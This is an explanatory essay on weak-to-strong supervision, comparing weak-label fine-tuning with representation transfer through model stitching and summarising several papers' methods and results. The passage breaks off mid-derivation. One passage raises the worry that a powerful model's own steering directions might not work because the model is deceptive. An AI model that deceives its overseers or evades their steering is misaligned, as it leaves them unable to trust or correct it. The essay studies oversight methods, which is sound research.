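# Representation transfer and weak-label fine-tuning as ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one

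## The problem: using a weak model's concept without its lack of precision

Weak-to-strong supervision uses a less capable AI model to direct a more capable one. Researchers study it because people increasingly have to oversee AI systems whose work they cannot fully check, and a small model is a convenient stand-in for the human overseer. The two main methods are weak-label fine-tuning and representation transfer. In weak-label fine-tuning, the less capable model (the weak supervisor) labels examples, and researchers train the more capable one (the strong model) further on those labels as if they were correct. In representation transfer, researchers locate a concept in the numbers the weak supervisor computes as it processes text, then use a fitted map to carry it into the strong model. Both methods aim to transfer a concept that the weak supervisor represents only roughly and that the strong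 model probably represents better.

John Wentworth's LessWrong post *Toy Problem: Detective Story Alignment* (2020) gives a small example of the problem. Someone trains a simple topic model, a program that groups documents by the words they tend to share, on a set of books and recognises one of the resulting topics as detective stories. The task is to use that topic to get detective stories out of GPT, a much stronger language model. The hard part is Wentworth's condition that the final system's concept of a detective story must be able to be more precise than the topic model's.

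Wentworth pictures the books as points in a space, where the real detective stories form an irregular cloud. The topic model approximates this cloud with an ellipse in roughly the right place, while GPT presumably represents the outline much more exactly. So the ellipse should identify the cloud, and GPT should supply its shape. GPT may have no single variable that marks a book as belonging to the cloud, and it may not use clusters at all. Wentworth still expects it to contain something equivalent, because the pattern is in the books themselves, and a model that matches the books well will match the pattern too.

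Filtering GPT's random stories with the topic model fails the condition, because the ellipse then determines which ones count as detective stories. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 2% of GPT's random stories are detective stories, and that the topic model accepts 90% of those and 3% of everything else. Out of 10,000 stories, it accepts 180 detective stories and 294 others, so only 38% of the output is detective fiction. Drawing more samples doesn't change that share. A better writer than GPT would improve the prose but wouldn't correct the topic model's boundary. The filter also discards 20 real detective stories, probably the unusual ones.

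Wentworth was ultimately concerned with human values, which are harder to pin down than a genre. He offered the toy problem as a model of how to point stably at a concept, how an aligned AI might produce an aligned successor, and how an AI might improve its own notion of what people value. He hoped for a "basin of attraction", in which a good-enough starting notion improves over time until it reaches the real one. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post in his *Alignment Newsletter*, placed it in a family of toy problems in which a weak AI system plays the human's part. He favoured solving such problems now and scaling up the solutions, a plan he said depends on no new problems appearing once the AI system is superintelligent. He believed that none would, but knew that others disagreed.

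Commenters on the post proposed ways around the filter. One was to find and use whichever of the strong model's learned clusters overlaps most with the topic model's. Someone objected that measuring overlap requires a space common to both models, and a more complex model probably uses different features and distances. Another proposal was to multiply the two models' next-word probabilities during generation, then fine-tune GPT on the resulting books so that it no longer depends on the topic model. One commenter doubted that anything so simple would work reliably.

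### Directions inside a model

A later commenter suggested a way to connect the two spaces. Following the suggestion takes some vocabulary.

A GPT-style language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. It has a stack of layers, each of which revises the output of the layer below. Every layer produces a vector for each token, with 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest. These vectors are called activations, and many properties of a text correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of activations.

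A probe is a small classifier that reads such a property off. A linear probe scores an activation vector h as

w · h + b

where the weights w and the offset b come from fitting to labelled examples, and a score above zero means, say, "detective story". A steering vector v serves to change behaviour. Researchers add it to the activations while the model is generating, so that h becomes

h + αv

and the number α sets how hard to push. A common recipe for v is the average activation on detective stories minus the average on other stories. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, list both probes and steering vectors among the techniques that interpretability researchers have proposed alongside prompting and fine-tuning, the two usual ways of controlling what a model writes.

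The commenter was writing in 2023 or later, since the comment mentions Vicuna-13B, a model released that year. The proposal swaps the topic model for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and takes GPT-2 XL, which has 48, as the strong model. It runs as follows:

- Find a "detective story" vector in GPT-2 small and check that adding it makes the model write more detective stories.
- Fit a linear map that predicts GPT-2 XL's activations at layer 12 from GPT-2 small's activations at layer 3 on the same text. Both layers sit a quarter of the way up.
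- Pass the detective vector through the map, add the result to GPT-2 XL's activations, and see whether that model also writes more detective stories.

Joining two networks in this way is called model stitching. The fitted function is an activation map, and a map from the weak model to the strong one is an upward map.

Transferring a steering vector from a weaker model gives a partly independent estimate of the same concept. One could instead estimate the vector directly from GPT-2 XL's own activations, which gives a native direction, and in most settings that would be the natural thing to try. But the commenter worried that in a powerful model a native vector might not do what its makers wanted, perhaps because the model is deceptive.

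The commenter argued that if the mapped vector worked, this would be good evidence of having really steered the larger model, because neither the vector nor the map was optimised for its effect on GPT-2 XL's output. The vector comes from GPT-2 small alone, and the map comes from matching activations.

This seems right, since a random direction in a 1,600-dimensional space would hardly ever produce detective stories, so success would show that the map transfers meaning between the models. But success would be much weaker evidence that Wentworth's condition is met. If the small model's vector mixes detection with murders and foggy streets, the mapped vector may well carry the same mixture, and the count of detective-like stories would still go up in both models. The test can show that the direction points to the right general concept, but a separate measurement is needed to show whether the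 steered model then follows its own precise version of that concept or the small model's rougher one.

The commenter expected GPT-2 small to be too weak for the experiment and suggested going from GPT-2 XL to Vicuna-13B. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen and colleagues (2025) later fitted maps between smaller and larger models within the GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma-2 families, and used such maps to transfer probes and steering vectors.

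### The weak-to-strong experiment

Weak-label fine-tuning has a standard three-step experimental set-up, which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023).

1. They make a weak supervisor, usually by fine-tuning a small pretrained model on correct labels for some task. (A pretrained model has been through its main training on a large body of text.) The weak supervisor then labels fresh examples, mistakes included.
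2. They fine-tune a strong pretrained model on those weak labels. The result is the student.
3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the strong model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, which stands in for everything the strong model can bring to the task.

A student trained to imitate its supervisor might do no better than the supervisor, since a perfect imitator reproduces every mistake. But Burns and colleagues argue that a strong pretrained model should already have good representations of the relevant tasks. For example, a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. The weak labels then only have to draw out an ability the student already has. In the experiments, the students usually beat their supervisors, though they mostly fell well short of the ceiling.

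A model's latent knowledge is what it represents internally but does not reliably express in its outputs. GPT's sharp outline of the detective cloud would be an example. Burns and colleagues connect their work to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge from a superhuman model even under worst-case assumptions, which Christiano and colleagues posed in 2022. They also cite Wentworth's 2020 hypothesis that neural networks tend to develop "natural abstractions", which are easier to elicit. If he is right, strong models will tend to contain concepts that both representation transfer and weak-label fine-tuning can try to elicit.

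### Two scores

Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

A value of 1 means the student does as well as if it had trained on correct labels, and 0 means it does no better than the weak supervisor. The value is negative if the student does worse than the supervisor. The same formula works for representation transfer, with the transferred probe's score in place of the student's.

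The error-copying rate looks only at the items that the weak supervisor gets wrong:

error-copying rate = (items where the strong model gives the weak supervisor's wrong answer) / (items the weak supervisor gets wrong)

Two students can recover the same share of the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling while copying different shares of the supervisor's errors. In a made-up test of 1,000 yes-or-no items, the supervisor gets 700 right and the strong ceiling is 900. Student A corrects 100 of the supervisor's 300 mistakes and adds none of its own. Student B corrects 200 of them but gets 100 items wrong that the supervisor had right. Both students score 800 and so recover half the gap, but A has copied two thirds of the supervisor's errors and B only one third.

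In general, let e be the share of items that the supervisor gets wrong, c the error-copying rate, and d the share of the supervisor's correct answers that the student spoils. On a task with two possible answers, the student's gain over the supervisor is

e(1 − c) − (1 − e)d

and the performance gap recovered is this gain divided by the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A given gain is compatible with many pairs of c and d, so the performance gap recovered cannot reveal how much copying went on.

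A and B are equally accurate, but they are not equally good for an overseer. The supervisor also makes all 200 of A's errors, so checking A's answers against the supervisor's judgement would never reveal them. B's 100 new errors at least appear as disagreements, although the supervisor can't tell them apart from B's 200 corrections.

However, a model can have an error-copying rate above zero without imitating the supervisor, because some items are hard for every model. If the ceiling model's 100 errors all fall among the supervisor's 300, its error-copying rate is one third, even though it never saw a weak label. In that case, Student B's error-copying rate is no higher than the ceiling model's.

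Burns and colleagues give two reasons why experiments on today's models may make weak supervision look more effective than it would be with future models. First, future models will probably have detailed representations of human behaviour, whereas today's strong models may lack the features needed to imitate a small model's mistakes. Future models could therefore copy a human overseer's errors more readily than current imitation rates suggest. Second, today's strong models saw plenty of human-level performance in their pretraining text, which may make their knowledge easier to draw out than superhuman knowledge would be. This could inflate the performance gap recovered.

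### The two routes side by side

| | Weak-label fine-tuning | Representation transfer |
|---|---|---|
| What passes from the weak supervisor | Its answers, one for each example | A direction in its activations |
| Data needed, once a weak model exists | Unlabelled task examples for it to answer | Labelled examples to find the direction in the weak model, and unlabelled text run through both models to fit the map |
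| Access needed to the weak supervisor | Its outputs | Its activations |
| What changes in the strong model | Its weights | Nothing, for a probe; the activations during generation, for a steering vector |

The two methods introduce errors in different ways. In weak-label fine-tuning, the strong model trains on the weak model's wrong answers. If those errors follow a pattern, thousands of examples will repeat it, and the strong model can learn it as part of the task. In representation transfer, the strong model never trains on wrong answers, but the direction may already be inaccurate in the weak model, and an imperfect map can make it less accurate. It is hard to say in advance which kind of error does more damage.

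Representation transfer also needs a weak model between the human and the strong model, because nobody can read a "detective story" vector out of a person's head and fit a map from it. People must have some reason to trust that weak model's representation of the concept. Wentworth's topic model has no stack of layers to stitch from, so the commenter had to replace it with GPT-2 small. Weak-label fine-tuning can do without a weak model because people can write the labels themselves, although the experiments use one there too.

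Experiments then need to show which route elicits more of what the strong model already represents, measured by performance gap recovered, and which copies fewer of the weak supervisor's errors.

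## Training the strong model on the weak model's labels

Each step of weak-label fine-tuning involves choices that affect how many of the supervisor's errors the student picks up.

### The procedure

The first step is to split the correctly labelled examples into two halves and train the weak supervisor on one of them. If the supervisor labelled its own training examples, its accuracy would be overstated, because it was trained on the correct answers. Burns and colleagues kept related items, such as questions that share a premise, in the same half.

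The supervisor then labels the other half, whose correct labels the student never sees. A hard label is just an answer, such as "yes". A soft label is a probability, such as 0.6 for "yes". If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of q and the student gives it p, the usual training loss (cross-entropy) is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

and it is smallest when p equals q. A soft label of 0.55 therefore pulls the student only towards near-indifference, while the hard version rounds it up to 1 and pulls as strongly as any other label. Burns and colleagues found that their supervisors' probabilities were usually well calibrated, so errors were more common among the unsure answers, and soft labels should do less damage there. The case for hard labels is mostly practical. People can usually give an answer more easily than a reliable probability, and in a task like chess, with many possible moves,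 one best move is simpler to train on.

The third step is to train the strong model on these labels. Full fine-tuning adjusts all its weights. Freezing the model and training only a linear head takes less compute. The head is a probe on the strong model's last activations, fitted to the weak labels. This leaves the model's features unchanged, but the head can use only knowledge that those activations represent linearly. With correct labels, linear heads averaged 72% on a subset of Burns and colleagues' language tasks, and full fine-tuning averaged 82%. Burns and colleagues still found the same qualitative patterns with linear heads, and used these heads to try out ideas quickly. A common compromise is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small, low-rank correction to them.

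Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole model on weak labels and then fitted a linear head to its new activations with correct labels. Accuracy averaged 78%, so training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to extract linearly. This suggests that a student trained on weak labels can represent more than it outputs, but the method is only diagnostic because an overseer wouldn't have the correct labels for the second stage.

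The choice of when to stop training also matters, because more epochs (passes through the training data) make the student fit the weak labels more closely, including their errors. Training can stop after a fixed number of epochs or when the student's agreement with held-out weak labels peaks. Stopping when its accuracy on correct labels peaks would work better, but a real overseer doesn't have those labels.

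The last step is to score the student against correct labels on a separate test set. The supervisor's answers on that set are worth saving too, since they are needed to calculate the error-copying rate. It also helps to score the strong model before any fine-tuning.

### The 2023 results

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They tested the models on yes-or-no questions made from 22 language datasets, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

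| Task | Weak labels | Training | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Soft | 2 epochs, stopping by agreement with held-out weak labels | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess | Hard | 5 epochs, no early stopping | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and over 40% at best when the two models were close in size |
| Reward modelling | Soft | 1 epoch, no early stopping | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

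With the supervisor held fixed, larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less of it on chess. Chess results improved when training went in small steps, with each student labelling new puzzles for a slightly larger one. This method helped little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Training the strong model first on the text of the replies, without preference labels, did help reward modelling, raising the share of the gap recovered by roughly 10 to 20 points.

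The results vary too widely for a single figure to describe the method. Reward modelling, the task closest to how companies train chatbots to behave, had the worst results.

### Learning to predict the supervisor

A strong model that reproduced the weak model's labels perfectly would also reproduce their errors, so it would recover none of the performance gap. It can outperform the weak model only if it learns the task from the labels without fitting their errors.

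The student's accuracy on correct labels usually keeps rising during training when the two models are close in size, but when they are far apart it often peaks and then falls well before the end of the first epoch. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises examples it has seen several times. Here the student hasn't seen any example twice, so it must be learning something general about how the supervisor errs.

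On the language tasks, stopping at the true peak would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than the legitimate rule, which is based on agreement with held-out weak labels. That rule can miss a student learning the supervisor's errors, because learning them increases this agreement. In reward modelling, stopping at the peak gained about 5 points.

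Burns and colleagues also measured how often students agreed with their supervisors. The agreement rate was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, so the students must have copied some of the supervisors' errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have a hard time fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

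How much a strong student improves on its weak labels depends on the kind of errors they contain. In one test, Burns and colleagues took a single model's activations for a set of science questions. The supervisor was a linear head that could use only some of the numbers in each activation vector. The student was a head that could use all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor perfectly. The student ended up hardly better than the supervisor. When the weak labels were equally accurate but their errors were random, the student did much better than its labels.

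In a second test, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor trivial to copy by stating its verdict on the answer in a sentence added to every prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with around 20% on the original tasks. Copying would be harder for a future model that predicts people well, because it would at least have to work out the verdict for itself.

### The confidence loss

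The best remedy that Burns and colleagues found for language tasks lets the student hold on to its own answer when it disagrees with a label. Write f for the student's probability of "yes", w for the supervisor's, and f̂ for the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The loss is

(1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

where CE is the cross-entropy of the student's prediction against the second quantity. This is the same as training on a single blended target,

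(1 − α)w + αf̂

For example, suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student becomes only slightly more confident.

The method treats a disagreement the same way whether the student or the supervisor is right, so it relies on the student usually being right when the two disagree. This is unlikely to hold before the student has learned what the task is, so the weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. Burns and colleagues also set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch rounds to 1, which stops the student from giving the same answer to everything. Setting the threshold this way requires knowing roughly how common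 each answer is, and they considered it practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. When the gap between the models was large, stopping training when the student's true accuracy peaked, rather than choosing the stopping point with weak labels, improved results by only about 5 points, down from 15. The method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for small students, and it barely helped when the prompt contained the supervisor's answer, recovering 4.6% of the gap on average.

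Several more familiar remedies mostly failed in preliminary tests. Stronger weight decay, dropout and LoRA, which all limit how freely the model can change, did not significantly improve results, and neither did training a linear head before the rest of the model. Keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. Burns and colleagues didn't tune these methods carefully, and later researchers have had better results with both limiting change and filtering labels.

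### A proof that naive fine-tuning is limited

In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) prove that the error of naive fine-tuning cannot fall below a certain level in a simplified setting. The strong model's answers are a mixture of several concepts, which could be personas or styles of reasoning, and the aim is to bring out one of them. Each concept is a linear function of the input. The weak supervisor demonstrates the right concept, but with the wrong coefficients. Fine-tuning fits the strong model to the weak labels, with a penalty of strength η for moving away from the original model.

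Let W be the squared bias of the weak supervisor and S that of the original strong model. The student's expected error is then at least

W / (1 + η)² + η²S / (1 + η)²

plus a third term that is never negative. With η at zero, the whole of W remains. With a very large η, the whole of S remains. Intermediate values trade one for the other, and the best that the two terms can reach is WS / (W + S), or half of either bias when they are equal. The number of examples doesn't appear in the bound, so more weak labels can't push the error below it.

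The result depends on the supervisor's errors being systematic. If they are random noise, fine-tuning with η at zero is unbiased and more data helps, much as in Burns and colleagues' test with random errors. The theoretical model also doesn't account for a student that finds some errors harder to fit than others, which Burns and colleagues seem to have observed. Other theorists, working from different assumptions, have proved that training on weak labels can bring substantial gains, so this proof shows one way fine-tuning can fail, not that it always will.

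Somerstep and colleagues did find the failure in real models. They had small models answer questions like a pirate and fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on the answers. The student learned the voice, but the content of its answers became substantially worse. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the original model listed some, while the student said in pirate dialect that it would be "instructin'" the user to come up with them. In mathematics, training GPT-3.5-Turbo on weak models' solutions often made it perform much worse than before.

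They argue that weak supervision has succeeded only if the student beats the same strong model without weak supervision. Beating the supervisor is much easier when the student started far above it. In Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

Somerstep and colleagues propose label refinement as an alternative. They put some weakly labelled examples in the strong model's prompt, have it write new answers to the remaining training questions, and fine-tune it on those answers. The weak examples then only need to show which concept is wanted. In one example, a small model answered in a pirate's voice that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. GPT-3.5-Turbo, shown other pirate answers, gave the correct name, Paul Newman, in the same voice.

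In one comparison, Llama-2-7B supervised the training of GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4o graded the trained model's answers to 100 factual questions, scoring content and style out of ten. The answers scored 7.3 for content and 8.0 for style with refinement, and 3.8 and 8.4 when the weak labels passed through an intermediate model without refinement.

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) show in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that refinement also has a limit. The strong model has to infer the intended concept from flawed examples, and it generally leaves some probability on the wrong concepts. Some refined labels therefore come from those concepts, and collecting more labels doesn't remove the error. The 2024 analysis found that this part of the error shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt, so it may be small in practice. Somerstep,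 Ritov and colleagues also describe an idealised procedure, based on deconvolution (recovering a distribution from a blurred version of it), that converges on the right answer. They say it may be impractical for tasks like mathematical reasoning, but it shows that in their setting the data contain enough information to do better than either fine-tuning or refinement.

### Learning which labels to trust

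Another way to reduce copying is to remove wrong labels before training the student. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use the supervisor's activations, rather than its stated confidence, to judge which labels are correct. They train a small neural network to predict whether each answer is correct, using the supervisor's last-layer activation at the answer's final token. Training this network requires labelled examples, but they can come from a different dataset. The network then scores the supervisor's answers on the unlabelled target data, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring ones.

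The trust function is essentially a nonlinear probe on the weak model, so this version of weak-label fine-tuning also needs access to the weak model's activations. The probe uses them to predict whether an answer is correct, and nothing from them goes into the strong model.

For general knowledge, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the function on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and applied it to five other multiple-choice benchmarks. When Qwen3-0.6B was the supervisor, it scored 53% on those benchmarks, but 98% of the selected labels were correct. They trained eight students on the selected labels and compared the results with training on the same number of correct labels. The selected labels gave significantly better results for one student, significantly worse results for two, and about the same results for the other five.

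Their metric is stricter than the performance gap recovered because it measures improvement over the untrained student's score instead of the supervisor's. The two metrics can differ greatly, as they do for OLMo2-13B with a 1B supervisor that scored 43.1%. The third column below is calculated from the published accuracies.

| Training of OLMo2-13B | Accuracy | Gap recovered, counting from the supervisor | Gap recovered, counting from the untrained student |
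|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 81% | 0% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 83% | 12% |
| Weak labels chosen by the trust function | 80.9% | 99% | 96% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |

Before any training, this student already "recovers" 81% of the gap, so the labels account for almost none of the 83% recovered with random weak labels. This is a strong reason to report the untrained score every time.

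Results were less even in competition mathematics and chess. In mathematics, only 69% of one supervisor's filtered labels were correct. Students trained on filtered labels made 89% to 92% of the improvement that correct labels brought, compared with 73% to 85% for unfiltered labels. In chess, where the function was trained and used on puzzles from the same source, the largest Qwen student solved 44.1% of test puzzles after training on filtered labels and 39.9% after training on the dataset's own answers. The largest OLMo student solved 41.5% with filtered labels and 54.5% with the dataset's answers.

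Uzunoğlu and colleagues investigated why weak labels could beat correct ones by keeping the selected puzzles and replacing the supervisor's moves with the dataset's. The Qwen student still scored 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from using the function to select puzzles. Some of the supervisor's supposed mistakes were also good moves that the dataset didn't list. The 39.9% is a poor ceiling because a student trained on correct answers to equally well-chosen puzzles does better.

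The selected puzzles were easier than average, but that doesn't explain much of the gain. Randomly chosen weak labels with the same mix of difficulty helped the smaller students somewhat but didn't help the larger ones. The preference for easy items could matter more in oversight, where people most need help with the hard cases. The function also became less reliable when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess, so an overseer would need a set of reliably labelled problems that closely resemble the unlabelled ones.

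### Keeping the strong model's features in place

The results so far come from students tested on roughly the kind of data they trained on, or don't separate those tests from tests on other kinds of data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on weak labels from one preference dataset and tested them on others of the same broad kind. They used three datasets about helpful replies and three about harmless ones. The supervisors were a 1B Llama model and a 1.7B Qwen model, and the students were 8B models from the same families.

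Students that did well on their own dataset often transferred poorly. Le and colleagues suspected that training on weak labels pulls the strong model's features towards quirks of the source data, at the expense of broader ones from pretraining. Their remedy, Representation Anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the original strong model and penalises the student for moving away from it. For each token of a reply, let h be the student's last-layer activation, h₀ the frozen copy's, and n the length of these vectors. The loss becomes

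weak-label loss + λ · average of ‖h − h₀‖² / n

with the average taken over each reply's tokens and added up for the two replies in a pair. Training took about 14% longer in a representative run, and the frozen copy isn't needed afterwards.

With Llama models and weak labels from the HelpSteer3 dataset, the accuracies were:

| Test dataset | Weak supervisor | Student, ordinary fine-tuning | Student, anchored | Strong model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels |
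|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.0% | 75.7% | 77.6% | 79.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 63.9% | 68.7% | 71.8% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 53.0% | 54.4% | 61.2% | 61.0% |

This was one of the more favourable cases. Across all datasets and both model families, anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods.

Simpler limits on training gave part of the benefit of anchoring. On Anthropic Helpful, the student beat the supervisor by 8.2 points with anchoring, 3.8 with early stopping and 2.9 with a smaller LoRA update. Penalizing changes to the weights instead of the activations gave a 4.2-point gain there, but it beat anchoring on UltraFeedback. Burns and colleagues saw no gain from similar restrictions, but they tested on the same kind of data they trained on, where any loss of general features would be harder to notice.

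The evidence about features fits Le and colleagues' explanation but doesn't prove it. Anchored students generally stayed closer to the original model's activations. Linear probes trained on correct labels also did better on anchored students' activations than on ordinary students', by 4.1 points on HelpSteer3, 4.9 on Anthropic Helpful and 0.9 on UltraFeedback. But the students that stayed closest to the original model were not the best. Le and colleagues tried three values of λ, and the smallest worked best. Weaker anchoring might do better still, since they tested no smaller value above zero. Representation transfer with a probe avoids changing the strong model's activations because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

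Le and colleagues' results suggest that weak labels cause a fairly small part of the students' shortfall. The paper compares each student with a strong model trained on correct labels from the dataset used to test the student. Ordinary students scored 6.4 points lower on average, and strong models trained on correct labels from the source dataset still scored 5.2 points lower. The weak labels therefore accounted for about 1.2 points, which anchoring cut to 0.2. In anchoring's worst case, with Qwen models going from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, the student scored 56.8% and its supervisor 59.4%. The strong model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels scored 58.4%, still below the weak supervisor.

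## Carrying a labelled direction from the weak model into the strong one

Representation transfer can use a map in either direction between the two models. Let g be an activation vector in the weak model and h the strong model's activation vector on the same text. The upward map predicts h from g, and the downward map predicts g from h:

h ≈ Ag + a

g ≈ Bh + c

A and B are matrices, and a and c are fixed offsets.

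### Finding the concept in the weak model

The simplest method is the difference of means, the common recipe for steering vectors. For N₊ examples that have the property and N₋ that lack it, the direction is

v = (1/N₊) Σ g(positive examples) − (1/N₋) Σ g(negative examples)

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CONTRANS*, took each activation at the last token of the example. For honesty, they put every question to the model twice, once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a dishonest one. Subtracting one set of activations from the other then mostly cancels out the question's topic and grammar. For emotions such as fear and happiness, they used 200 examples each, though 20 already gave good results.

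The alternative is to train a probe. Logistic regression labels each example y = +1 or −1 and finds the weights w and offset b that minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−y(w · g + b))) + λ‖w‖²

where a larger λ keeps the weights smaller. *RAPTOR* (2026) uses probes of this kind to produce concept vectors for steering, and tunes λ because it affects both the probe's accuracy and the stability of its direction.

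The two methods can give different directions. Suppose the detective stories in the sample are also longer than the others. The difference of means will then include whatever the weak model computes about length. A probe may give length little weight if other features separate the classes better. So v describes how activations differ between the classes, which suits steering, and w describes how to tell the classes apart, which suits reading.

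The direction is worth testing on held-out labelled examples before transferring it, since the weak model may not represent the concept at all. Dong and colleagues tried to transfer emotion vectors among five Pythia models. The six emotions formed distinguishable groups in the activations only in models with at least 410 million parameters, and vectors from the two smaller models didn't improve any other model's accuracy.

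### Running both models on the same text

Researchers fit the map on text without concept labels. They run both models on the same passages, and each token yields one activation vector from each model. Chen and colleagues used 180,000 passages of web text, each up to 512 tokens long, or 128 for the Gemma models. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, used ten million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of pretraining text. Dong and colleagues used 2,000 items from a dataset of Wikipedia sentences.

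*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that if the map's training text is unrelated to the concept, a transferred direction can work only to the extent that the map matches up the directions along which the two models encode the concept. A map fitted on labelled detective stories might work for the less interesting reason that it had picked up the labels, which is why they are left out.

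Matching activations token by token requires both models to split text into the same tokens, which is one reason to stay within a model family. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) recorded activations only at the final token of each prompt, where they can draw on everything before it. Every prompt has a final token, so this method also works across families, but it yields only one pair of vectors per prompt at each layer.

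The text used to fit the map should also resemble the text on which people will use the direction. Chen and colleagues got weak results when they tried to transfer vectors for formatting instructions from small to large chat versions of Gemma-2. They had taken the vectors from the end of chat prompts, just after the special markers that separate speakers' turns. They suspect the results were weak because the web text used to fit the map contained no such markers. For their own chat models, Bello and colleagues used chat data for a third of the text.

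### Choosing which layers to pair

The most common rule pairs layers at equal relative depth. If the weak model has L_w layers and the strong model L_s, layer ℓ of the strong model goes with layer

ℓ × L_w / L_s

of the weak one, rounded down.

Chen and colleagues fixed a layer in the weak model and matched it to the strong model's most correlated layer, using singular vector canonical correlation analysis. This method keeps the directions in which each layer's activations vary most, finds pairs of directions, one from each model, whose values rise and fall together, and averages their correlations. Layer 6 of GPT-2 small's 12 layers matched layer 10 of GPT-2 medium's 24, although layer 12 is at the same relative depth. In Gemma-2, layer 20 of the 2B model matched layer 33 of the 9B model, and both are a little over three quarters of the way up.

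The two layers may not need to match exactly in relative depth. Bello and colleagues recommend layers of similar relative depth, but their published settings pair layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B with layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, about three quarters of the way up the first model and halfway up the second. The transferred vectors still steered the 9B model. For one behaviour, they first tried various layers and strengths until they found a layer in each model where steering worked. This is a sensible way to find a working vector, but it weakens the argument that a working vector is independent evidence, because they chose the layer for its effect on the strong model's output.

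### MATCHA's learned layer map

A layer of the strong model may have no single counterpart. Sudakov and colleagues' method, MATCHA, predicts each layer of one model from a mixture of all the layers of the other. Going upward, it works like this:

1. Both models read a prompt, and researchers record the final token's activation at every layer. They rescale each layer so that those with large numbers don't dominate.
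2. Each strong layer ℓ has a query q_ℓ, a learned vector that is the same for every prompt. It can't depend on the strong model's activations, because those are what the map has to predict.
3. A learned matrix turns the activation at each weak layer j into a key k_j, which does change with the prompt.
4. The score for the two layers is q_ℓ · k_j / √d, where d is the length of the vectors. A softmax function turns the scores for strong layer ℓ into positive weights α_ℓj that add up to 1.
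5. These weights give a weighted average of the weak activations, Σ α_ℓj g_j.
6. A projection matrix, shared by all layers, converts this average to the strong model's width, and a small two-layer network adds a nonlinear correction.

Steps 2 to 4 are the cross-attention layer map. It outputs a table of weights with a row for each strong layer and a column for each weak layer. A row of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 (invented numbers) would mean that the strong layer draws mainly on the second of three weak layers. Training adjusts all the learned parts together to minimise the squared error of the predictions.

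Sudakov and colleagues fitted maps for 42 ordered pairs of models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. The learned weights broadly followed relative depth, but each layer drew on a band of layers in the other model. Keeping only the highest-weighted layer or using the same weights for every prompt made the predictions clearly worse.

In one test, Sudakov and colleagues checked whether the predicted activation nearest to a prompt's true activation was the prediction for that same prompt. For maps from models with fewer layers to models with more, MATCHA passed 96% of the time, or 86% when the relative-depth rule replaced its learned layer map. Command-V, an earlier method that fits a separate linear regression for each pair of layers at equal relative depth, passed 47% of the time. Most of the improvement over Command-V therefore came from the way MATCHA converts features, and the learned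 layer map added about 10 points. Sudakov and colleagues call this group of maps "smaller to bigger", but it includes the map from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-3B, which has more layers but fewer parameters.

### Fitting the map

For a single pair of layers, the usual map is a linear regression with many outputs. Let the rows of G be the weak model's activations and the rows of H the strong model's, after subtracting each model's average. Least squares finds the A that minimises ‖GAᵀ − H‖², where ᵀ marks a transposed matrix, and the solution is

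Aᵀ = (GᵀG)⁻¹GᵀH

Dong and colleagues calculate it by singular value decomposition, which writes G as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the axes along which the weak activations vary, and the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values, which measure how much they vary along each. The solution becomes

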